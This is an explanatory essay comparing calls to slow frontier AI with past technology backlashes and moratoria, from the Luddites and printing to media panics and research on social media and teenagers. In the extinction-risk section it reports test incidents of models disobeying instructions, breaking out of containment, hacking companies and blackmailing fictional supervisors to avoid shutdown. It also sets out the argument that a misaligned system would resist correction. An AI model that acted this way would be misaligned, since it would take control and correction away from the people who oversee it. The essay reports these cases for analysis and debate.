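# Past technology backlashes and moratoria as precedents for AI

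## What are people comparing when they compare AI with earlier technologies?

Many new technologies have met public opposition, including textile machinery, radio, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Some of that opposition faded without effect, and some stopped or delayed the technology for decades. Campaigners, and lately some staff at artificial intelligence (AI) companies, are asking for slower development of AI. Supporters of a slowdown cite dangerous technologies that governments or scientists held back, while opponents cite past scares that came to nothing. The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

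The two sides often have different things in mind, both when they speak of stopping a technology and when they speak of fearing one.

### Backlash, moratorium and restraint

A technology backlash is organised or widespread public opposition to a technology, or to the way companies and governments introduce it. Opposition to AI is a current example. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that by June 2026 New York had moved closer to a legal pause on new data centres, and graduating students were booing commencement speakers who praised AI. The unease extends beyond protesters. The Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I'll take my iPod (if I can find it)* quotes Pew Research figures showing that 40 percent of Americans expect AI to have a bad effect on society, 16 percent expect a good one, and 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly.

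A moratorium halts an activity for what is meant to be a limited time. It can be voluntary or legally binding. In the 1970s, researchers working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and later replaced it with guidelines. A moratorium on AI could exempt some work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to allow enough time for safety research, but its proposal would still permit narrow AI systems for problems in biology and medicine, and would permit more kinds of work as understanding improved.

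A de facto moratorium is a halt that occurs because regulators, funders or the public withhold approval, money or acceptance, even though no rule forbids the activity. Geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, comes close. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes the lack of progress to opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.

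Technological restraint, the broadest of these terms, covers any decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that someone had a strong reason to pursue. For example, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust".

Some writers define restraint more narrowly. Maas uses "restraint" only for an indefinite refusal to develop or deploy a technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The definition affects what a case is evidence for. For example, a government that cancels a promising weapon to save money has shown restraint in the broad sense, but its decision is weak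 evidence that a company would give up a profitable AI system to protect other people.

### Four complaints that people run together

Much of the best-known history concerns the complaint that a technology corrupts morals or minds, which was the main charge against printing, novels, radio and television. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces this complaint from Greek philosophers who worried about writing through eighteenth-century alarm at "reading mania". In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben calls such periods of intense worry among the general population technology panics, drawing on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's older idea of a moral panic. In ordinary use a moral panic is alarm out of proportion to the evidence, so a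 writer who uses the label has already judged the fear to be wrong.

The Luddites had a different grievance. These English textile workers, who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, feared for their livelihoods. Factory owners were using wider, faster machines to cut wages and replace trained artisans with unskilled labour. The journalist Brian Merchant told NPR that the workers hated this use of the machinery more than the machinery itself.

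Other campaigns have concerned harm to users. Victorian railway passengers were said to suffer from "railway neurosis". The campaign over phones and social media is mainly of this kind, since its central claim is that the products damage young people's mental health, though it also includes the older worry about corrupted minds. Opponents of genetically modified crops feared harm to the people who would eat them and to the environment.

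The remaining complaint is that a technology could cause a catastrophe, harming even people who had never used it or agreed to it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The recombinant DNA researchers worried that a dangerous new organism might escape from a laboratory. The movement against nuclear power had several grievances, but the fear of a major reactor accident set it apart from most disputes over industry.

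AI attracts all of these complaints at once. *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for his firm a16z, lists together the complaints that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality and help bad people do awful things. People then use replies to one complaint against another. *Free AI* (2026), a column on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, opens with protesters who shout that AI will kill everyone, but much of its answer is about data centres' water use and past predictions of mass unemployment that proved wrong. Those predictions are a reasonable precedent for fears about jobs, but they have almost no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control, because they were forecasts about employment.

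### Why some researchers fear extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses one starts with AI companies' goal of building systems that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and eventually superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what aims a system will pursue in situations its training did not cover. A system whose aims differed from its makers' would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would prevent it from achieving those aims. If it could also plan better than the people overseeing it, it might succeed, and people might not get another chance to correct it. Researchers call the work of giving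 AI systems the intended aims "alignment".

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned of this danger for years, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". The programme also mentions reports of frontier models that disobeyed instructions during tests, broke out of containment and hacked real companies, and of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in simulations to avoid being shut down. These incidents are evidence that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want, but they are much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat every effort to stop it.

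Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are high, given how severe it would be. Scher summarises an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers as finding a median estimate of "something like" a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone if development continues. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The percentages are judgements, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to derive them. Their main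 value is as evidence that people who know the technology take the danger seriously.

Other experts reject the claim or doubt it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the quality of the evidence. In a WIRED panel summarised in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she argues that people often discuss extinction without anything quantifiable, while concrete technical dangers, such as AI in the operation of nuclear systems, need rigorous assessment. Other objections are about priorities and don't settle whether the risk is real. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that regulation built around "a future fantasy"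 loses sight of where power already lies. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

Scientists dispute whether AI poses a threat at all, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law. Such deep disagreement is unusual among the technologies that people compare with AI. After Hiroshima, nobody could dispute that nuclear weapons were a threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, found that writers still make the comparison because of the size of the possible harm. The review also lists the lack of scientific consensus about AI among the comparison's limits.

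### The two arguments from history

Andreessen makes the broadest argument against alarm, that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, adds that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon take control itself. PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) lists past fears, from train travel wrecking the human body to the Y2K computer bug. This argument usually comes with a second one, that nobody can stop a technology anyway. *Free AI* asks whether slowing innovation has ever worked and answers, "I don't think so." Orben cites research from 1998 in which 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. Officials who believe this have little reason to try, which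 can help make the belief true.

The opposing argument is that societies have often rejected or slowed technologies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Grace concludes that "people make real choices about technology", and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most suppose. Maas adds many examples from military history, in which states gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The geographer Thomas Dekeyser makes a similar case about more radical refusals in *Tech Refusal Has a Very Long History*, from Tech Won't Save Us.

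Opponents of an AI slowdown argue that past fears about technology were mistaken and that past resistance failed. Supporters argue that some past dangers were real and that people managed to hold the technology back. Each side is making two claims, and either claim can be true without the other. Someone can believe that the danger from AI is real but a slowdown is unworkable, or that a slowdown is feasible but pointless. Andreessen, who opposes a slowdown, concedes that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

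A warning is most easily mistaken for a false alarm when people act on it and succeed. PJ Media's list of false alarms includes the hole in the ozone layer and Y2K, but people acted on both warnings. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and programmers spent years correcting dates in software. How bad an uncorrected Y2K would have been is still debated, but the absence of a disaster after so much work is poor evidence that the warning was false. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody acted.

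Success in holding back a technology does not show that the fear of it was sound. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. That caution held back a valuable technology and may well have led to more deaths.

| | Resistance stopped or limited the technology | Resistance failed |
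|---|---|---|
| **Fear largely borne out** | Chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans: they thinned the ozone layer, and governments phased them out | Textile machines: the Luddites' trade declined, and their revolt was a failure |
| **Fear not borne out** | Genetically modified food in much of Europe: the feared illnesses have not appeared, yet farmers there grow very little of it | Radio: worry about its effects on children practically disappeared, and almost every home had a set |

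Each placement depends on whose fear one means. The Luddites were right about their own trade. The investor David Friedberg, quoted by NPR, calls the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", but he is answering a prediction about employment in general. The radio entry is also less certain than it looks. Orben's history shows that parents stopped worrying about radio as they began to worry about newer media, but it does not show that heavy listening did children no harm.

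Technologies that were never built are harder to recall as precedents for AI. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because nobody built it. Maas argues that people largely forget unbuilt technologies like this but remember failures of arms control, so they underestimate how often restraint has happened. He also grants that people cancelled some projects because they thought them unworkable or too expensive, and those cases are weak evidence about whether fear alone can stop a technology that works.

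## Why did resistance to printing, textile machines and mass media mostly fail?

People who call resistance to technology futile usually think of the Luddites and of the many critics who thought novels, radio or television would ruin the young. The British state crushed the Luddites' organised campaign. Few of the media critics organised in that way. They lost mainly because the public got used to each medium and began to worry about the next one.

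### What the Luddites wanted

In 1811 framework knitters around Nottingham made stockings on hand-powered frames, mostly at home or in small workshops. Some employers had begun to use wide frames, which made broad pieces of knitted cloth that less skilled workers could cut and sew into stockings. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* is a sympathetic history of the Luddites, says the wide frame was no great technical advance and that its stockings were worse because they fell apart at the seam. In Yorkshire the threatened workers were the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and in Lancashire they were the handloom weavers.

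Old laws gave these trades some protection by requiring seven-year apprenticeships and setting standards for cloth, but Merchant says that the early factory owners ignored them. Workers petitioned Parliament to enforce the laws, set a minimum wage and end payment in goods instead of money. Some people also proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to support displaced workers. Parliament rejected these proposals, and in 1809 it repealed the old rules for the woollen industry. Unions were illegal, so workers could not legally bargain together.

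On 11 March 1811 a group of knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, destroyed 63 wide frames. The attacks spread north over the following year. The attackers mainly targeted employers who had cut wages or broken agreements, and they often sent a letter with demands first. They signed their letters "General Ludd", after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed two frames in 1779. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

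Luddite resistance to textile machines was frightening. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* quotes a poster from early 1812 that offered a £200 reward after armed men with covered faces entered George Ball's house near Nottingham, beat him and broke five frames. That April, Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

The government sent around 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence by large majorities. Lord Byron opposed the measure in his maiden speech, telling the Lords that only "absolute want" could have driven the men to it. A special court at York tried more than 60 people in January 1813, and the authorities hanged 17. The movement faded after that, with a last run of attacks in 1816.

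### Why they lost

Transformer argues that the Luddites lost because the machines helped far more people than they hurt. Textiles employed as many as a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and most bands had fewer than a dozen members. The core of the movement was relatively privileged skilled men who were losing protections that unskilled labourers had never had. Almost everyone else got cheaper cloth, and the gains were large enough that the winners could ignore the losers' anger.

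The number of Luddites probably understates their support, because few people join a secret movement when they could be hanged for it. But they won little sympathy outside the places that depended on the textile trade, and local sympathy was of limited use because hardly any working men could vote.

Economic historians put more weight on which side the government took. Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that European rulers had for centuries blocked machines that replaced workers, because unemployed craftsmen might riot and the rulers gained little from the machines. An imperial edict of 1685, for example, banned the ribbon loom in the German lands. Frey thinks Britain broke this pattern because merchants and manufacturers had gained power in Parliament, and because a state that fell behind its rivals in trade would be weaker in war. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990),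 Joel Mokyr also attributes part of Britain's lead to its government's siding with innovators.

Machine-breakers sometimes succeeded even when the government opposed them. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. The courts punished them harshly, but Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not come back on the old scale. Many farmers had little reason to replace them, because winter labour was cheap. Textile manufacturers stood to gain far more from their machines, so they had much more reason to defend them.

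Policy probably could not have kept textile-making in cottages. Bateman, the interview's host, can imagine regulators keeping Uber out to protect taxi drivers, but finds it much harder to imagine cloth-making never moving into factories. Merchant replies that the alternative was to bring machinery into workshops where the workers had a say over how to use it. Asked for similar cases, he cites the car plants of 60 or 70 years ago, whose workers could afford houses and had good pensions, but concedes that there are few such cases.

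### Were the Luddites wrong?

Economists call the belief that new machines cause permanent unemployment the "Luddite fallacy". Britain as a whole did become far richer, and new industries eventually created many jobs, but that took decades. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of workers in Manchester in the 1840s.

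A knitter who was 25 at the time of the Arnold attack would have been 54 by 1840. Later prosperity did little to help him, so it is not evidence that he misjudged his own interests. Machines may not have caused all his trouble, though. War with France had raised food prices and closed export markets, the population was growing quickly, and historians still disagree about how long wages stagnated.

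Merchant credits the Luddites with some success after their defeat. He says the revolt helped workers see themselves as a class, and that some former Luddites joined the campaign to legalise unions, which Parliament did in 1824. It's hard to say how much of that reform would have happened without the Luddites, since many other workers wanted it too.

### Printing in Venice and Istanbul

More than three centuries before the Luddites, Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on Murano, was in much the same position. In the early 1470s he urged the Doge of Venice to act against the city's new printing presses. He complained that cheap copies of Ovid were teaching girls to sin and that printers were driving scribes like him into poverty. Monasteries did earn a good deal from copying manuscripts, but the Doge ignored his appeal. Transformer gives the same explanation as for the Luddites: few Venetians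 copied manuscripts for a living, while everyone who could read gained access to far more books.

The Ottoman Empire is often cited as a place where resistance to printing succeeded, because printing in Arabic script took hold there more than 250 years after Gutenberg. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Kathryn Schwartz, 2017) found very little evidence for the ban described in the popular account, which it traced to European writers. In that account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and the ban held until 1727, when Ibrahim Müteferrika got permission to open a press in Istanbul. Jewish printers were already working in the city by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed.

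Müteferrika published only 17 titles before his death in the 1740s, which suggests that few people wanted to buy printed books. Opposition may still have played some part, since scribes had the same reasons as de Strata to dislike the press, and Müteferrika's permit excluded religious works. But the case is better evidence that a useful technology can spread slowly than that a ruler can hold one back for centuries by decree.

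### Scares over novels, radio, comics and television

De Strata's worry about Ovid recurred with most later media. GovLoop's *The future is bad for you, and always has been* quotes a 1790 warning that novels and plays had "poisoned the mind and corrupted the morals of many a promising youth". In the 1930s, popular articles predicted that radio would produce a generation of weak, socially undeveloped children who never played outdoors. Part of the alarm came from how fast radio spread. Orben cites 1.5 million American radio sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. Parents also felt they had lost control of what came into the home, and the director of the Child Study Association of America wrote in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

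Critics of comic books won much of what they asked for, even though their case was weak. In 1954, when Americans were worried about rising juvenile delinquency, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to children's maladjustment. A congressional subcommittee investigated, and publishers adopted a strict code on what comics could show. Wertham's evidence was poor, and the researcher Carol Tilley showed in 2012 that he had falsified some of it. Orben notes that adolescent aggression was still a major problem after the restrictions.

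Policymakers reached a conclusion about television that much of the research did not support. An American task force called television violence a major contributory factor in the country's violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Researchers are divided over violence in video games, so the common claim that research has shown these games to be harmless is too strong.

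### Why the same panic keeps returning

Orben calls the repetition the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll the same boulder up a hill for ever. The cycle has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads quickly and takes up a visible share of children's time. People tend to assume that technology drives social change by itself, so they blame the new device for whatever already worries them about the young. Editors, politicians and religious leaders then spread the alarm.
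2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win headlines by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, which is easier than dealing with inequality or poor schools. They then pass the search for a solution to scientists, who gain funding and prestige from it.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no shared theory that carries over from the previous medium. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which content affects which children, or whether troubled children are simply more drawn to the medium.
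4. **No progress, then a new panic.** Useful answers come too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology becomes popular, and the public, politicians and researchers all turn to it.

Because of this last stage, the end of a panic, such as the one over radio, is weak evidence that the medium was harmless. Research did not reassure the public in any of the cases Orben discusses.

Orben still sees reason to worry about new technologies. She expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful one, and she wants society to be able to spot and curtail it quickly. David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on it that control is slow and expensive. Orben suggests acting early on incomplete evidence,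 then monitoring each policy and correcting it. Both this approach and waiting for conclusive evidence are gambles.

### Do past false alarms show that this one is false?

Critics of alarm about AI often treat these scares as a forecast of how current fears will turn out. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, answers a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI by noting that grim predictions about new technologies go back to Socrates. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* reviews nine panics, from writing to social media, and calls the record nearly one-sided. It was inspired by Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built largely with AI. Maynard's initiative, Future of Being Human, lists what appears to be the same site on its page *Advanced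 Technology Transitions*.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, who met this argument in interviews about phones and social media, objects to its logic. The argument is that because some feared technologies turned out to be harmless, a new technology that worries people will be harmless too. That would follow only if every feared technology had been harmless, and Newport gives nuclear weapons, unregulated industrial food production and television as counterexamples.

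A defender can reply that the argument is only about odds, and Dossier does put it as a bet. If nine out of ten past alarms were false, a new one is probably false too, unless there is specific evidence for it. That is a sensible starting point, but it requires a fair sample of past alarms. A timeline of moral panics isn't one, because it leaves out warnings that turned out to be justified. Comic mistakes are also more fun to retell. Many people have heard of "bicycle face", a disfigurement that critics in the 1890s blamed on cycling, but far fewer know who first warned about asbestos.

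Early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were right but had little effect for decades, because the products were profitable and the harm built up slowly. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last kinds of asbestos in 1999. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the next year that lead would poison the public so gradually that the fuel would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. Manufacturers suspended sales for about a year, but resumed them after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

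Whether a fear counts as a false alarm also depends on how it is worded. Dossier lists television as a false alarm and Newport lists it as a true one, because Dossier refers to predictions that it would dissolve the family, and Newport to warnings that it would change American social life. Dossier also dismisses the scare over Kodak's portable camera of 1888 because photography did not end civilisation. But the complaint at the time was about privacy, and in 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited "instantaneous photographs" in the article that shaped American privacy law.

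A wrong prediction can also distract people from a real harm that nobody predicted. In ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, a longtime internet safety writer looks back at his 1994 guide for parents. The guide focused on dangers that turned out to be rare, and none of his early work covered cyberbullying or obsessive use.

The telephone is a clear exception to the claim, made by Andreessen and others, that every important technology causes a panic. The writer Andrew Heisel reviewed over 40,000 articles, mainly from the telephone's first 30 years, and found "no evidence of panic", according to his New York Times essay, which Currier (2026) excerpts. His finding also contradicts *Free Speech Future*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, which says that "every transformative technology" triggers fear and demands for control.

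The early telephone wasn't even especially safe. Al Jazeera's *150 عاما على "ألو" الأولى*, an Arabic summary of the essay, recounts that a man died of an electric shock in 1911 when he picked up a receiver. Heisel attributes the lack of alarm to Americans' reverence for inventors at the time, and to the cord, which meant that people could not carry a telephone around all day. The telephone also counts against an idea that the Harvard Gazette attributes to the Intel researcher Genevieve Bell, that moral panics surface when technologies change people's relationship to time, space and each other. The telephone changed all three and caused little alarm. If new technologies do not automatically cause alarm, then alarm is at least weak evidence that something about a technology deserves a closer look.

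The Los Angeles Times opinion column *The freak-out over AI data centers is creating a moral panic* (2026) cites a poll in which more people would rather have a nuclear power plant or steel factory nearby than a data centre, and calls this a moral panic. It acknowledges that panics often exaggerate real problems and that data centres use a lot of water. It also says that people in a panic can't recognise it until it is over. If so, critics' denials that they are panicking aren't evidence either way, and only evidence about data centres can settle the question. The column adds that a similar panic "killed the nuclear industry for a generation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such alarms come to nothing.

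### Will the backlash against AI fail too?

Transformer expects workers' opposition to AI to be noisy and unsuccessful, as the Luddites' was. If AI does legal work, junior lawyers will suffer, but most people will pay lower legal fees. Transformer adds that very few groups of workers have ever blocked a technology entirely in the long run.

The article also concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants, writers and other professionals, who make up a larger share of the population than ever before and have great influence over politics and the media. This weakens its forecast. The Luddites had no comparable influence, which is a major difference if Frey and Mokyr are right that the Luddites lost largely because Parliament sided with their employers. Many professionals also have legal ways to resist. Doctors and lawyers already work under licensing rules that reserve certain tasks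 for qualified people, and they can lobby to keep those rules.

Transformer also concedes that the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones could be longer than in the industrial revolution, and may never close. It says that the more labour a technology could save, the more likely it is to meet serious barriers. This seems to conflict with its account of the 1810s, when large gains helped the machines spread despite resistance. Both claims can hold if the outcome depends on how widely the losses spread. Cheaper cloth benefited millions and harmed a few trades, while a technology that could do most office work would threaten the jobs of many of its own customers.

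Blocking a technology "entirely" is also a demanding test. A profession that kept AI out of its work for 20 years would fail it, even though most of its older members would have kept their jobs until they retired. Still, protecting jobs is a different aim from slowing frontier AI. Lawyers could keep AI out of the courtroom while companies went on training more capable systems, and workers who won good compensation might drop their opposition. Neither outcome would do much to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI.

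## How strong is the evidence that phones and social media harm young people?

Worry about phones and social media looks like the next round of the cycle Orben described, after radio, comics and television, but the evidence is much better this time. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of thousands of teenagers, compared colleges that got Facebook at different times, and paid tens of thousands of people to deactivate their accounts. Many of these studies find some harm. Researchers disagree about how large it is, whom it affects most, and whether it explains why far more teenagers are depressed than 15 years ago.

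### Haidt's case and Odgers's reply

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for serious harm in his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He starts by pointing out that depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers rose sharply from about 2012, especially among girls, and that several other Western countries saw similar rises. In the same years, most teenagers replaced basic phones with smartphones that had front-facing cameras and apps such as Instagram.

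Haidt argues that phones harm young people by taking time away from sleep and from seeing friends in person, breaking up their attention, and encouraging compulsive use. He thinks social media harms girls more because the most popular platforms are visual and lead them to compare their looks and popularity with other people's. He also thinks the harm is worst during puberty.

Finally, Haidt argues that the harm is collective. A girl who leaves Instagram on her own loses touch with her friends, so each girl stays because the others do. In *The Case Against Social Media* (After Babel, 2026), Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch call this a collective action trap. If they are right, experiments in which individuals quit will underestimate the effect of everyone quitting, and parents cannot solve the problem one family at a time.

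In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book for Nature, the psychologist Candice Odgers objects that two trends rising together do not show that one causes the other. Hundreds of researchers have looked for the large effects Haidt describes, she writes, and have found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where studies do find a link over time, she thinks it usually runs the other way, because teenagers who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. The other causes she lists include access to guns, discrimination, sexual abuse, the opioid epidemic and economic hardship.

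Odgers and Haidt disagree less about policy than about the science. Odgers wants considerable reforms to the platforms and calls many of Haidt's proposals reasonable, but she thinks age limits and phone bans are unlikely to work and might backfire.

### Surveys of teenagers

The sceptics' most cited evidence is *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), by Orben and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski. They used three large American and British surveys, with 355,358 respondents in all. Researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from surveys like these, partly because there are so many ways to analyse them. A researcher can include or exclude television, for example, or measure wellbeing with one question or ten. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019) puts the number of possible analyses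 at over 600 million. Orben and Przybylski ran a large sample of them and looked at the whole range of results.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, which they judged too small to justify a change in policy. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with wellbeing as technology use was, and the negative association with being bullied was 4.3 times as large as that with technology use.

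The figure of 0.4 percent makes the association sound smaller than it is, because explained variation is the square of the correlation, which is about 0.06. A teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average reports wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations below average, which is close to what the later experiments found. The potato comparison shows that a correlation this small can arise without any causal effect, since nobody thinks potatoes make teenagers unhappy, but it doesn't show that social media is as harmless as potatoes.

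Haidt and Rausch object that such analyses combine different technologies, different outcomes, and both sexes. They prefer a 2019 study by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. The participants came from the Millennium Cohort Study, which was also one of Orben and Przybylski's three surveys. The two results can both be correct, because Kelly and colleagues compared the heaviest users of one technology with the lightest, while Orben and Przybylski averaged over all users of many technologies. But neither result shows whether social media made the heavy users depressed.

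Most surveys also measure use crudely. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre in 2019, one expert pointed out that a few hours of schoolwork on a computer counted the same as a few hours of scrolling late at night. The problem has persisted. For *Time Out* (2025), Sursely, Baran and colleagues searched for studies that measured anything other than time, and had to discard 133 of 217 because they relied on duration.

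### Does heavy use come before depression?

Studies that follow the same teenagers for years can test Odgers's suggestion that depression leads to heavy use. Evidence against it has grown since 2024. Haidt and Rausch cite analyses of an American study that has followed more than 10,000 children since they were nine or ten. In one, increases in social media use preceded increases in depression. In another, earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later social media use.

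*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study, reported a similar pattern in June 2026 among 1,195 Melbourne adolescents surveyed every year. Among those who used social media for over two hours a day, about 6 more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. The uncertainty range was about 3 to 10. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13, which fits Haidt's claim about puberty.

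Still, one thing can come before another without causing it. A girl whose parents separate may start spending more time online right away and become depressed months later. Researchers can adjust only for the events and circumstances they have measured.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's gradual rollout unintentionally created something closer to an experiment. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread college by college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when it reached 775 colleges and matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This method removes the effects of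 permanent differences between colleges and of events that affected all students alike. It assumes that mental health at the two sets of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend, an assumption they tested in several ways.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at most risk of mental illness. It was also larger for students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus, which suggests that unfavourable comparison with others was a cause.

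Because Facebook reached nearly everyone at a college at once, the estimate includes collective harm of the kind Haidt describes. Yet it is about the same size as the effects found in experiments where individuals quit. This is weak evidence against the idea that the collective harm is many times larger than the individual harm, because Facebook in 2005 had no news feed and students used it on computers. The students were also young adults, and social media could affect a 13-year-old with a smartphone quite differently.

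Other researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in the same way. According to Haidt and Rausch, such studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened as broadband arrived, mostly among young people and especially young women. But broadband gives people access to much more than social media. Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media.

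### Paying people to leave

The economist Hunt Allcott has led the largest experiments. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020), the researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They randomly chose some of the 61 percent who would give up Facebook for four weeks for less than $102, and paid them to do it. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that the usual correlational methods would have suggested a much larger harm.

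*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and far bigger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis. They paid about a quarter of each group to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

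Leaving Facebook improved participants' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, the effect of leaving Instagram was 0.111. That fits Haidt's account of who suffers most, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The effect of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35, which his account would not have predicted.

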